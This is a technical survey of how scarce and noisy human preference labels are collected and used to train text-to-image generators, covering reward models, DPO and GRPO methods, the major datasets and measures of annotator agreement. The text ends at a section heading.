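# Scarce and noisy human preference labels in the training of image generators

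## How human choices between images train a generator

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers usually build one in two stages. During pretraining, the generator learns to produce pictures like those in a very large collection of captioned images. During preference tuning, people compare pictures from generators, and further training shifts the generator towards the kind they pick. Pretraining alone leaves faults that people notice at once. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists wrong numbers of objects, distorted or duplicated limbs, and styles that most viewers dislike.

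Preference tuning uses preference labels, each of which records that a person looked at two images for the same prompt and either chose one or called a tie. Researchers often describe these labels as scarcer and less consistent than comparable choices about text. How much that matters depends on how the labels are processed and used to train the generator.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

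Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, and it learns to do so by practising on spoiled images. In the standard recipe, which Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out, training takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

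The step number $t$ runs from 1 to $T$ (Ho and colleagues use 1,000). As $t$ increases, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the picture is almost clean at small $t$ and almost entirely noise at $t = T$. A neural network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction and does not depend on human preferences.

To make a new picture, the sampler starts with pure noise and removes it step by step. At each step it subtracts a scaled portion of the predicted noise and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives the prompt, which steers every step. Two runs on the same prompt start from different noise and produce different pictures, so people can choose between them.

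Many recent generators use flow matching, a variant of diffusion. The noisy image lies on a straight line between the clean image and the noise, and the network predicts the direction along that line, called the "velocity". Sampling then takes only a few dozen steps (40 by default in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium) and is deterministic once the initial noise is drawn.

### How people supply the labels

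*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest arrangement, a web application of the same name in which a user types their own prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The application replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the comparisons continue until the user changes the prompt. The team also piloted a version with four images and one with two images and no tie button. Two images with ties gave the best agreement between raters and kept users most engaged.

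ImageReward used trained, paid annotators, who first rated each image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, and then ranked four to nine images for the same prompt. Inspectors checked the work and sent invalid annotations back. A ranking of nine images without ties yields 36 pairs, but they all come from one person's ordering, so they carry much less independent evidence than 36 separate judgments would. In the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), paid annotators for a production model pick only the best and worst of several candidates, or mark the whole set as unsatisfactory. If there is a reference image, they compare the candidates with it, and a candidate that differs greatly from it becomes the losing image in a pair.

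### From choices to a reward

A choice gives an order but no score. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It supposes that each image $x$ has a hidden reward $r(c,x)$ for the prompt $c$, and that the chance of image 1 beating image 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x_1) - r(c,x_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

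The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. A reward model is a network $r_\phi$ that estimates the hidden reward from preference labels. Training minimises the following loss over pairs of a winner $x^w$ and a loser $x^l$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(c,x^w) - r_\phi(c,x^l)\big)\big]$$

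Suppose the reward model already scores one image 3 points above the other. If the label agrees, the loss is 0.05 and the network barely changes. If someone recorded the label backwards, the loss is 3.05 and the gradient on the score gap is about twenty times as large. Labels that contradict a clear pattern therefore have an outsized influence, whether or not they are correct.

The loss depends only on differences between the rewards of images made for the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the rewards of all answers to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. The labels alone therefore cannot show whether a good picture of a horse deserves a higher score than a good picture of a harbour.

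Reward models differ in how they are trained. Kirstain and colleagues handle a tie by setting the target at one half for each image, and they give less weight to pairs from frequently repeated prompts so that a few common prompts do not dominate. Xu and colleagues' reward model overfitted quickly, so they froze part of the network to slow the overfitting. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to a large dataset of about five million votes from Arena, a public site where people compare the output of competing models.

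### What the generator should become

Policy optimisation means changing the generator, the "policy", so that its images earn a higher reward. Pushing the reward up without limit would let the generator drift anywhere that the reward model happens to score well. The standard objective therefore charges for distance from a frozen copy of the starting generator, $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\;x\sim p_\theta}\big[r(c,x)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\big)$$

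The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the new distribution of images has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This objective has an exact solution:

$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\;p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\;\exp\!\big(r(c,x)/\beta\big)$$

The ideal new generator multiplies each of the old generator's probabilities by the exponential of reward over $\beta$, and $Z(c)$ makes the results sum to one. If the old generator produced two images equally often and their rewards differ by one point, the higher-reward image becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ magnifies a gap caused by an error in the learned reward just as much as an equal gap that people would confirm.

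### Sending the reward back through late denoising steps

A reward model is a neural network, so one can compute how its score would change with each pixel and carry this gradient back into the generator. Doing this through every denoising step takes too much memory, so Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), developed by Xu and colleagues, does it through only one. The sampler runs from pure noise to a randomly chosen step among the last ten of forty without keeping any gradients. It then takes one more step with gradients on and directly predicts the finished image, which the reward model scores. The gradient of the score then updates the generator.

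Xu and colleagues chose late steps after scoring the predicted final image at each step. Every score was low for the first 15 steps, good images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and after step 30 the scores separated good images from bad ones fairly well. Training was unstable when they used only the last step, so they pick a late step at random. They also mix in the pretraining loss to slow overfitting.

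### Treating denoising as a sequence of actions

Some rewards offer no gradient at all. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, use the file size of an image after compression as one example. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), borrows from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and makes the rewarded ones more likely. The situation at each moment consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the choice of the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward arrives only when the picture is complete. The basic update follows

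$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(x_0,c)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

which raises the probability of every step on a path in proportion to the reward at its end. The probability of a whole image is intractable for a diffusion model, but each single step is a draw from a Gaussian distribution, so its probability is easy to compute. A second version reuses images from a slightly older copy of the generator. It corrects for the mismatch with a ratio of new to old probabilities, and clips that ratio to keep any one update small.

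DDPO trained on at most 398 prompts at once, and later researchers found methods of its type unstable on larger sets. Two groups answered in May 2025 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a technique from language models. For each prompt the generator makes a group of images, and each image's "advantage" is its reward measured against the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

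Training makes images that score above their group's average more likely and those below it less likely. This is difficult with flow matching because its sampler makes no random choices that training could reinforce. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces that sampler with a random process that has the same distribution of images at every moment. It also uses only 10 sampling steps during training, but keeps all 40 for finished pictures. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of group comparison to both diffusion and flow models. It starts all images in a group from the same noise, because separate starting noise made its video training unstable.

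Liu and colleagues keep the KL term because they saw the variety of images collapse without it when they trained on a preference reward. But Xue and colleagues report that the term makes little difference, and they leave it out by default.

If eight images for a prompt are about equally good, their scores still differ slightly, perhaps only because of error in the reward model, and dividing by the standard deviation stretches those differences to the same scale as real ones. Another weakness has drawn more attention: the standard method gives one final score equally to every step, although early steps determine the layout and late ones the detail. Liu, He and Li (2026) note this in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, a survey of a literature of more than 200 papers.

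### Training on the labels directly

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model. It starts from the solution of the KL-regularised objective and reads it backwards. If the ideal generator has that form, its probabilities reveal the reward:

$$r(c,x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c)$$

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model cancels the hard-to-compute term $Z(c)$, because both images belong to the same prompt. This leaves a loss on the generator alone. Rafailov and colleagues made this argument for language models.

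Images need some further work, since nobody can compute the probability of a finished picture over all the paths that might lead to it. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, lay out the derivation. One writes the loss over whole denoising paths, replaces it with an upper bound that needs only a single random step, and then substitutes the easy process of adding noise for the hard one of removing it. In the form that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, give, with the prompt left out of the notation, the result is

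$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\, T\,\omega(\lambda_t)\,\big(\Delta^w - \Delta^l\big)\Big)\Big]$$

$$\Delta^w = \|\epsilon^w-\epsilon_\theta(x^w_t,t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^w-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^w_t,t)\|^2$$

with $\Delta^l$ defined in the same way for the loser. Training adds known noise $\epsilon^w$ to the winning image. The first squared term is the current generator's error in recovering that noise, and the other is the frozen copy's error on the same task. $\Delta^w$ is therefore negative when the generator has become better at denoising the winner than it was at the start. The loss falls as $\Delta^w$ drops below $\Delta^l$, that is, as the generator improves more on winners than on losers. The factor $\beta$ plays its earlier role as the price of moving away from the frozen copy, $T$ makes one random step stand for the whole path, and $\omega(\lambda_t)$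 weights the different noise levels. The sigmoid and logarithm are the Bradley-Terry loss again.

The loss depends only on the gap between $\Delta^w$ and $\Delta^l$, so it can fall even while the generator gets worse on the winning image, as long as it gets worse on the losing image faster. As Rafailov and colleagues show for the original method, the pairs that the model currently orders wrongly get the largest updates, and these will often include pairs whose winner and loser were swapped.

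Production systems use the same idea. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) and the Qwen-Image report describe a version for flow matching that uses errors in predicted velocity instead of errors in predicted noise.

A reward model uses what it learned from human labels to score new images that no person has seen. As the generator changes, these images look less and less like the ones people compared. This can lead to reward over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while people find the images no better, or worse. Diffusion-DPO uses the labels only on the pairs people compared, but those pairs become less representative of the generator's output as it moves away from the models that made them.

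### What "noisy" and "scarce" can mean

Label noise is any difference between the recorded labels and the preference to be learned, and there are at least three quite different kinds.

Careless error is the most obvious source of noise in preference labels. Zhang and colleagues show a pair of images from the Pick-a-Pic dataset for a prompt about the Titanic sinking into a glass of water. They judge the recorded winner to be obviously the worse picture. To screen out such labels, Kirstain and colleagues banned users who judged images implausibly fast, and Ban and colleagues removed careless voters before training.

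An attentive person may, by chance, choose differently when shown the same close pair again. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for this by making each choice probabilistic. If a pair splits 55 to 45 over many repetitions, that is evidence that the two images' rewards are close.

People also genuinely disagree about which image is better. Zhang and colleagues showed 25 participants two pictures of a girl who used to be a cat. Eighteen preferred the left one and seven the right. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those votes scores the left image 0.94 points higher. It would give the same figure if one person had wavered in those proportions, or if everyone had preferred the left image but 28% had clicked the wrong button.

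The three cases call for different treatment. Ideally, careless errors would be deleted, and more labels will average out chance variation. More labels will also give a precise estimate of a divided public's average preference, but that average may describe neither camp. Zhang and colleagues lower the weight of labels that look like minority choices, whether these come from mistakes or from taste. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) instead uses the anonymous user identifiers in Pick-a-Pic to fit separate preferences for 631 of its most active users. Choosing between these approaches is hardly a statistical question, because it means deciding whose preference the generator should serve.

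Systematic bias is error in one direction, so more labels of the same kind do not average it out. Ban and colleagues found that votes between pairs of images capture general appeal but are a weak guide to whether an image contains every object in the prompt. They therefore added separate checks for prompt faithfulness to the millions of votes they already had.

Preference data can be scarce even when labels are plentiful, because many labels may share the same prompt. *FestDPO* (2026) reports that the second version of Pick-a-Pic holds 851,293 pairs but only 58,960 prompts, or about 14 pairs per prompt. More pairs for the same prompt help rank its images more accurately, but add little information about subjects that no prompt mentions.

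Even a large preference dataset may have few repeated judgments of the same pair. HPSv2, another widely used collection, has about 798,000 choices over 434,000 pairs, fewer than two per pair on average. A reward model can still learn from single judgments because it pools evidence across similar images. But a single choice cannot show whether the person made a mistake, was undecided or has unusual taste. Telling these apart requires showing the same pair to the same person twice, and to other people as well.

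## How many human image labels exist and how they were collected

Papers on image generators often start from the premise that human labels are scarce. In the survey *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model*, Wu, Si and colleagues (2025) write that human annotation provides "high-quality but often limited datasets". In *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2025) justify a training method that needs no human labels on the grounds that they are expensive to collect.

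The open collections are large. Volunteers had made 968,965 choices in the Pick-a-Pic application by the time Kirstain and colleagues described it. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPD v2, a set of 798,090 choices often called HPSv2 after the reward model trained on it. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the MHP dataset, built from 918,315 pairs. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced HPDv3, which has more than a million comparisons.

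Two collections from Rapidata, a labelling company, are larger still by raw count. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) gathered over two million annotations to rank four generators, and *Beyond Image Preferences* (Kuhlmann-Joergensen, 2025) added 1.5 million ratings and marks. RichHF-18K, from *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023), is much smaller but more detailed. Its annotators scored single images, marked the flawed regions and picked out the prompt words that the image got wrong.

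| Collection | Year | Human labels | Distinct prompts | Who judged | Judgments per item | Source of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 2023 | 136,892 pairs | 8,878 | Annotators from a data company | One ranking per prompt, then inspected | DiffusionDB, mostly Stable Diffusion |
| Pick-a-Pic | 2023 | 968,965 choices | 66,798 | 6,394 volunteers | 1 | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, Stable Diffusion XL variants |
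| HPD v2 | 2023 | 798,090 choices | About 108,000 | 50 labellers, 7 checkers | 1 in training set, 10 in test set | Nine generators, including DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0; photographs |
| RichHF-18K | 2023 | 18,000 images, scored and marked | Sampled from Pick-a-Pic | Annotators | 3 | Pick-a-Pic |
| MHP | 2024 | 918,315 pairs | 66,389 | 170 annotators, 28 inspectors | 3, on four criteria | Nine generators, including Kolors and Stable Diffusion XL |
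| Rapidata benchmark | 2024 | Over 2 million annotations | About 280 | Worldwide online pool | Over 440 per image on average | DALL-E 3, Flux.1, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion |
| Rapidata rich feedback | 2025 | 1.5 million annotations | About 3,300 | 152,684 people | At least 20 per criterion | Seven generators, half the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
| HPDv3 | 2025 | 1.17 million comparisons | HPD v2 prompts, photo captions, Midjourney users' prompts | Screened annotators; Midjourney users | 9 to 19, except Midjourney choices | 16 generators, including FLUX.1 dev; Midjourney; photographs |

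These totals overlap, so adding them up would count some material twice. For example, HPDv3, which *PosterReward* (2026) presents as the set that scaled up the earlier ones, includes 327,763 images from HPD v2. The older sets are still heavily used. In November 2026, *Seeing Through Preferences* called Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and the HPD series the "primary source of supervision" for preference training.

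### Volunteers and paid labellers

Kirstain and colleagues found their volunteers through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Users signed in with a Gmail or Discord account and could make up to 1,000 choices, a limit the team raised from time to time. The average user made about 150 choices over ten prompts. A great advantage is that the person choosing also wrote the prompt and knows what they had in mind. But Wu, Hao and colleagues object that anonymity makes it hard to control quality or look for bias.

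Their own project hired contractors. Each candidate ranked 300 groups of images as a test, and 61% were hired. Candidates whose rankings differed from the checkers' could still pass if they adequately explained their choices. The contractors had no special training in art.

Later projects selected more strictly for agreement. The MHP team tested 210 people and disqualified those whose answers differed too much from the majority's, which left 198. Inspectors then reviewed a fifth of the data and sent back answers that differed greatly from their own. Ma and colleagues admitted only people who gave the accepted answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs from a set judged by professional artists. They then trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. Such screening keeps out careless workers, but it also excludes careful people with unusual taste, and the 95% filter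 removes the pairs people disagree about most, so the resulting dataset will show more agreement than exists among the public.

The teams also cleaned up the prompts. In DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion users' prompts and images, about 15% of prompts name the artist Greg Rutkowski and 28.5% contain the word "artstation", the name of an art website. Wu, Hao and colleagues had ChatGPT remove most of these style words and rewrite each prompt as one clear sentence. For MHP, GPT-4 wrote roughly 14,000 of the 66,389 prompts to cover subjects that users seldom request. These prompts broaden the dataset's coverage, but the labels they add are for pictures that no user had wanted.

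### Many labels from one decision

HPD v2's 798,090 pairwise labels come from about 111,500 rankings. Its training set has 107,515 groups of four images, each ranked by one person. Ranking four images produces six pairwise labels, so the training set has 645,090 labels. For the test set, ten people ranked each of 400 groups of nine or ten images, which gives another 153,000. ImageReward's 136,892 pairs also come from rankings, for only 8,878 prompts.

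HPD v2 contains 798,000 choices over about 660,000 distinct pairs of images, and all but 15,300 of those pairs have a single judgment. The dataset's abstract and *FestDPO* both give the usual figure of 434,000 pairs, which is wrong. That figure counts images, since the groups contain exactly 433,760 of them.

Pick-a-Pic has a different kind of repetition. Wu, Hao and colleagues found that 4.7% of its distinct prompts recur more than 50 times each and account for 34.9% of its instances. They report about 584,000 choices and 38,000 prompts, which implies that some 1,800 prompts account for about 204,000 choices, or roughly 115 each, while the remaining prompts average about 11.

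This happens because the application replaces only the rejected image. A user looking for one good picture can go on for a hundred rounds without changing the prompt, which yields a hundred labels on about a hundred images, all reflecting one person's taste. Many of the pairs will also share an image, because a strong favourite stays on the screen for many rounds.

Kirstain and colleagues gave frequent prompts less weight, which limits the influence of long sessions but adds no new subjects. The repetition is useful for some purposes. In *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026) treat all of a prompt's images as one list, score them with a reward model and train the generator on the whole list at once. Ma and colleagues instead limited repetition in HPDv3, where no prompt has more than 50 images.

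Some collections have many judgments of the same item, which can show whether people are closely divided on a pair, but they usually cover far fewer subjects than a training set needs. Rapidata's two million annotations cover only 4,512 images. For LPG-Bench, a test set of long prompts, *TIT-Score* (2025) had 15 people vote on each pair. An image won outright if at least eight of them expressed a preference and at least 75% of those chose it. MHP comes nearest to having both breadth and repeated judgments, with three people judging each of its 918,315 pairs. Its recorded label is the average of the three judgments.

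### Are there fewer labels than for text?

Open collections of text preferences are not obviously larger than the image ones. *UrbanAlign* (2026) lists HH-RLHF, SHP and Chatbot Arena as the text counterparts of HPD v2 and Pick-a-Pic. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, released in 2022, has about 170,000 comparisons of a chatbot's answers. SHP has 385,000, inferred from votes on Reddit posts. Nvidia's more recent HelpSteer3 has just over 40,000 preference samples. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* page lists 128,287 released votes from the text arena. HPD v2 alone contains more labels than these four sets together, though its rankings inflate the total.

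Text data has a clearer advantage over image data in the variety of prompts. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, arena prompts are almost never reused across pairs, so the released text votes cover nearly twice as many prompts as Pick-a-Pic with about an eighth as many labels. Not every image set has so few prompts. HPD v2 has about 108,000, close to the number in the text release, although about 28,000 of them are captions of ordinary photographs.

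Text also has a substitute for human labels that images mostly lack. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run code against tests, so developers can train on such tasks without asking people to compare answers. Software can also count the objects in a picture or read the lettering on a sign. But under the HPDv3 instructions, annotators must look beyond the match between text and image and weigh fine detail, artistry and aesthetics together. A program can't make that judgment by checking an answer. Image training would therefore depend more on human labels even if the two media had equal numbers of them.

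Public voting sites have collected more votes than any of the open datasets. Arena (2026) had counted 4,269,684 votes on its text-to-image leaderboard by 19 January 2026, and the leaderboard's art category alone had 953,510 by 29 November. Arena had more votes on text models, 9,241,799 by 22 November, but those votes covered 427 models, while the January image votes covered only 42. Image votes are therefore plentiful, at least for ranking generators, with about 102,000 per model compared with 22,000 per text model.

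Much of this material is not open. The 128,287 released text votes equal about 1.4% of the November count. Sacra, an investment research firm, put the total for the whole Arena platform at 82 million votes in June 2026. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) draws on more than 28 million votes about images, video and vision models from Arena and a second site, Artificial Analysis. Ban and colleagues trained their reward model on about five million Arena votes, more than in any open image collection.

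Companies that run their own generators can collect users' choices during ordinary use. Midjourney, a commercial image service, offers four images per prompt and records which one the user selects. Ma and colleagues gathered 150,000 pairs of such choices from Discord, the chat platform where Midjourney's users work in public. Midjourney's own records are presumably far larger. The shortage is worst for researchers outside these companies, as Kirstain and colleagues argued when they built Pick-a-Pic.

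### Time and money

Comparable prices per label, or per hour of work, are hard to find for either images or text. Records of annotation time are better, and they suggest that a single image choice takes seconds. Ma and colleagues give two examples from their annotation logs. Nine people took an average of 9.6 seconds each on one pair, and nineteen people took an average of 5.7 seconds each on the other, so each pair needed less than two minutes of work in total. If these examples were typical, the 652,000 newly annotated pairs in their training data took about 16,000 to 20,000 hours, not counting any pairs that failed the agreement filter. The fastest answer in the examples took less than one second, which is hardly enough time to read a prompt.

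Comparing two written answers probably takes longer than comparing two images. At 250 words a minute, reading two 300-word answers takes nearly two and a half minutes, before checking any facts. So people who complain that image labels are expensive probably don't mean that each one costs more than a text label. The expense comes from asking many people about each pair, or asking for more than a choice.

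Collection speed depends heavily on the method. ImageReward's annotators took two months to label 136,892 pairs. Besides rating and ranking the images, they had to categorise the prompts and flag problematic ones. Rapidata says in *On-Demand Human Preference Data for AI Training* that it collected over two million responses in "just a few days". This is the vendor's own account, and the work was much lighter than ImageReward's. In Rapidata's later collection, the average person supplied about ten annotations, too few to learn much about any individual's judgment. The company weights people's answers by their performance on earlier tasks.

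Generating the images also costs money. In November 2026, Arena listed a median price of $0.04 per image for the top-ranked generator in its art category. At that price, a million pairs of new images would cost about $80,000 before labeling. Ranking several images for each prompt reduces this cost because each image appears in several pairs. This is one reason the large collections have so few independent judgments.

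### Labels from old generators

Image generators have improved quickly, and Xian and colleagues warn that existing labels may stop working when developers move to a new model, such as from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 3.0. Developers would then have to collect new ones. In Pick-a-Pic, for example, Liang and colleagues found that only about 10% of images were free of visible faults and implausible content. Many of its labels probably come from people choosing the less flawed of two flawed images, so they are of limited help in choosing between two images without such flaws.

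Newer collections also become outdated as generators improve. Ma and colleagues released HPDv3 in 2025, partly because HPD v2 covered generators only up to Stable Diffusion 2.0. FLUX.1 dev was among the strongest open generators they added. In Arena's art ranking of November 2026, a compressed version of FLUX.1 dev came 85th of 88 models, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large came 83rd. These two models also supplied the images for Open-image-preferences, one of the more recent open sets. The experiment in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) used 150 difficult pairs, 100 from existing collections and 50 made for the study with Google Gemini, DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1 dev.

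To measure how well old labels carry over to a newer dataset, Ma and colleagues also trained the same kind of reward model on different collections and counted how often it picked the image that people preferred. Trained on HPD v2 alone, the model was right on 82.3% of HPD v2's test pairs but only 66.6% of HPDv3's. Training on their full mixture raised accuracy on HPDv3 to 76.9%. The age of the labels may explain some of the gap, but so may HPDv3's different prompts, its professional-quality photographs and its different group of labelers. Old labels can still be useful, since nearly half of the full mixture came from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and a filtered part of HPD v2.

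Academic researchers still test on generators as old as the labels. FestDPO used Pick-a-Pic's second version in September 2026, and Wang and colleagues tested their 2026 method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL. Pick-a-Pic's images come from models of the same generation, so these experiments largely avoid the mismatch a developer would face when applying the same labels to a current generator.

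## How often people agree about images and about text

A preference label is less useful if another person would have chosen the other image. Researchers measure how often this happens by showing each pair of images to several people and calculating the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which two people choose the same image. Two people guessing at random would agree on half of all pairs, so a rate of 65% is only 15 points better than guessing.

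Many papers correct for guessing with kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often people use each answer. Kappa is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. With two equally common answers, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. Cohen's kappa compares two people, Fleiss' kappa is used for larger groups, and Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also allows for missing answers. All three can be low despite high agreement when one answer dominates. If two people each call 90% of items acceptable, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

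### Choosing between two images

For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 778 pairs of images from 40 prompts. Two annotators made the same choice on 65.3% of pairs, and two researchers did so on 71.2%. These figures have margins of 5.6 and 11.1 points, so the researchers may not have been more consistent. A researcher agreed with a single annotator on 65.3% of pairs but with the annotators' majority choice on 73.4%, which suggests that pooling votes cancelled some individual variation.

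The same table gives an annotator's agreement with the annotators' majority as only 53.9%, which looks wrong. On average, members of a group cannot agree with their majority less often than they agree with one another, so the figure must come from a different calculation or a mistake. It is best ignored, although Wu and colleagues reprint it beside their own results.

Ten people ranked each group of images in the HPD v2 test set, and Wu and colleagues report that any two of them agreed 78.1% of the time on average. Agreement was 93.1% when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 61.6% for images from FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP, two weaker systems of similar quality.

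The 78.1% figure overstates agreement on the labels used in training. The test set includes five weak generators that are absent from the training set, which mostly compares Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0, DALL·E 2 and CogView2. For the six pairings of those four generators, agreement ranges from 62.1% to 66.0% and averages 65.1%, almost the same as the ImageReward figure. So when the generators are about equally good, two people choose the same image in about two-thirds of pairs.

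Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" of 59.9% for HPD v2 and 76.5% for HPDv3, and they take the rise as proof of a better dataset. They define convergence as agreement among annotators who judge pairs with the same prompt, but give no formula. It cannot be the ordinary agreement rate, because 59.9% is lower than the rate for any of the 45 pairings in Wu and colleagues' table. The "confidence score" that Ma and colleagues use to filter pairs is not a simple share of votes either. In their two published examples, an 8-to-1 vote scored 0.98, higher than the 0.95 for a 94.7% majority among 19 people.

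Even if the formula were clear, the rise would be hard to interpret. HPDv3 compares high-quality photographs and images from recent generators with images from much older generators, which makes the choices easier. Its annotators had also passed a test of how well they agreed with professional artists. The artists reached 80% convergence on the 600 pairs that supplied the test questions.

People agree more when the prompt makes one answer correct. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) uses 900 pairs of images in which one image matches the prompt and the other shows a more typical scene that contradicts it. Annotators' average kappa was 0.681, although individual pairs of annotators ranged from 0.405 to 0.874. In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), three people compared pictures made from descriptions that language models had written.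 They were unanimous on 73.8% of 160 pairs, which means that two people agreed about 82% of the time on average.

People seem to agree less about images when the prompts come from real users. Arabzadeh, Diaz and He (2024), in *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, had three people compare two grids of eight images each, with ties allowed. Kappa was 0.56 for short photo captions and 0.62 for long descriptions of photographs, but 0.41 for prompts that users had typed into a demonstration. When the grids for those users' prompts came from a generator and a smaller version of it, all three people agreed only 33.9% of the time. Preference datasets rely heavily on users' prompts and often compare closely related generators, so the lower figures are more relevant to them.

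### Scoring one image at a time

Some projects ask people to rate single images instead of comparing two. For RichHF-18K, three annotators scored each image on five-point scales. Liang and colleagues report that all three gave the same score for about 25% of images and stayed within one point of each other for about 85%. Chance could account for much of the second figure. If three people ignored the image and answered at random, choosing 3 half of the time, 2 a quarter of the time and 4 a quarter of the time, they would stay within one point of each other 72% of the time and give identical scores 16% of the time.

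In *EvalMuse-40K*, Han, Fan and colleagues (2024) asked three people to rate how well each image matched its prompt. They report that scores differed by less than one point for 75% of items. On a scale of whole points this would mean identical scores, so they may mean one point or less. Where scores differed by two points or more, they collected up to three more ratings and averaged all of them. The extra ratings make the average steadier but don't show that the raters agreed.

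Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, compared ratings with choices. They recruited 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, who judged 150 paintings on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Each specialist first rated every painting from 1 to 5. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs from their genre, with ties allowed. To make the two methods comparable, the researchers converted the ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.373 for the direct choices and 0.306 for those derived from ratings. All five specialists agreed on 42.4% of pairs when choosing directly and on 28.7% when their choices were derived from ratings.

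Comparing paintings therefore gave more consistent labels than rating them, but it took the experts about 108 hours, compared with 7 for the ratings. The experts also knew the paintings better by the time they compared them, and a five-point scale turns many slight preferences into ties. The paintings were not AI-generated, and specialists may make comparisons differently from ordinary users of an image generator.

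In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that people generally agreed more when rating single generated images than when choosing between two. Three people judged how well the images matched the prompt. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.39 to 0.60 for side-by-side choices. For three ways of rating single images, it was above 0.5 in all but one of 24 cases and reached 0.82.

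These results do not really conflict. Agreement on ratings rises when a collection contains both very good and very bad matches, because people easily put them at opposite ends of the scale. A choice between two good matches can still be difficult. For some ratings, Wiles and colleagues also broke the task into small questions about individual words or objects. Since Zhao and colleagues held the pairs fixed, their result is better evidence on whether to ask for a choice or a score.

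### Text labels show the same spread

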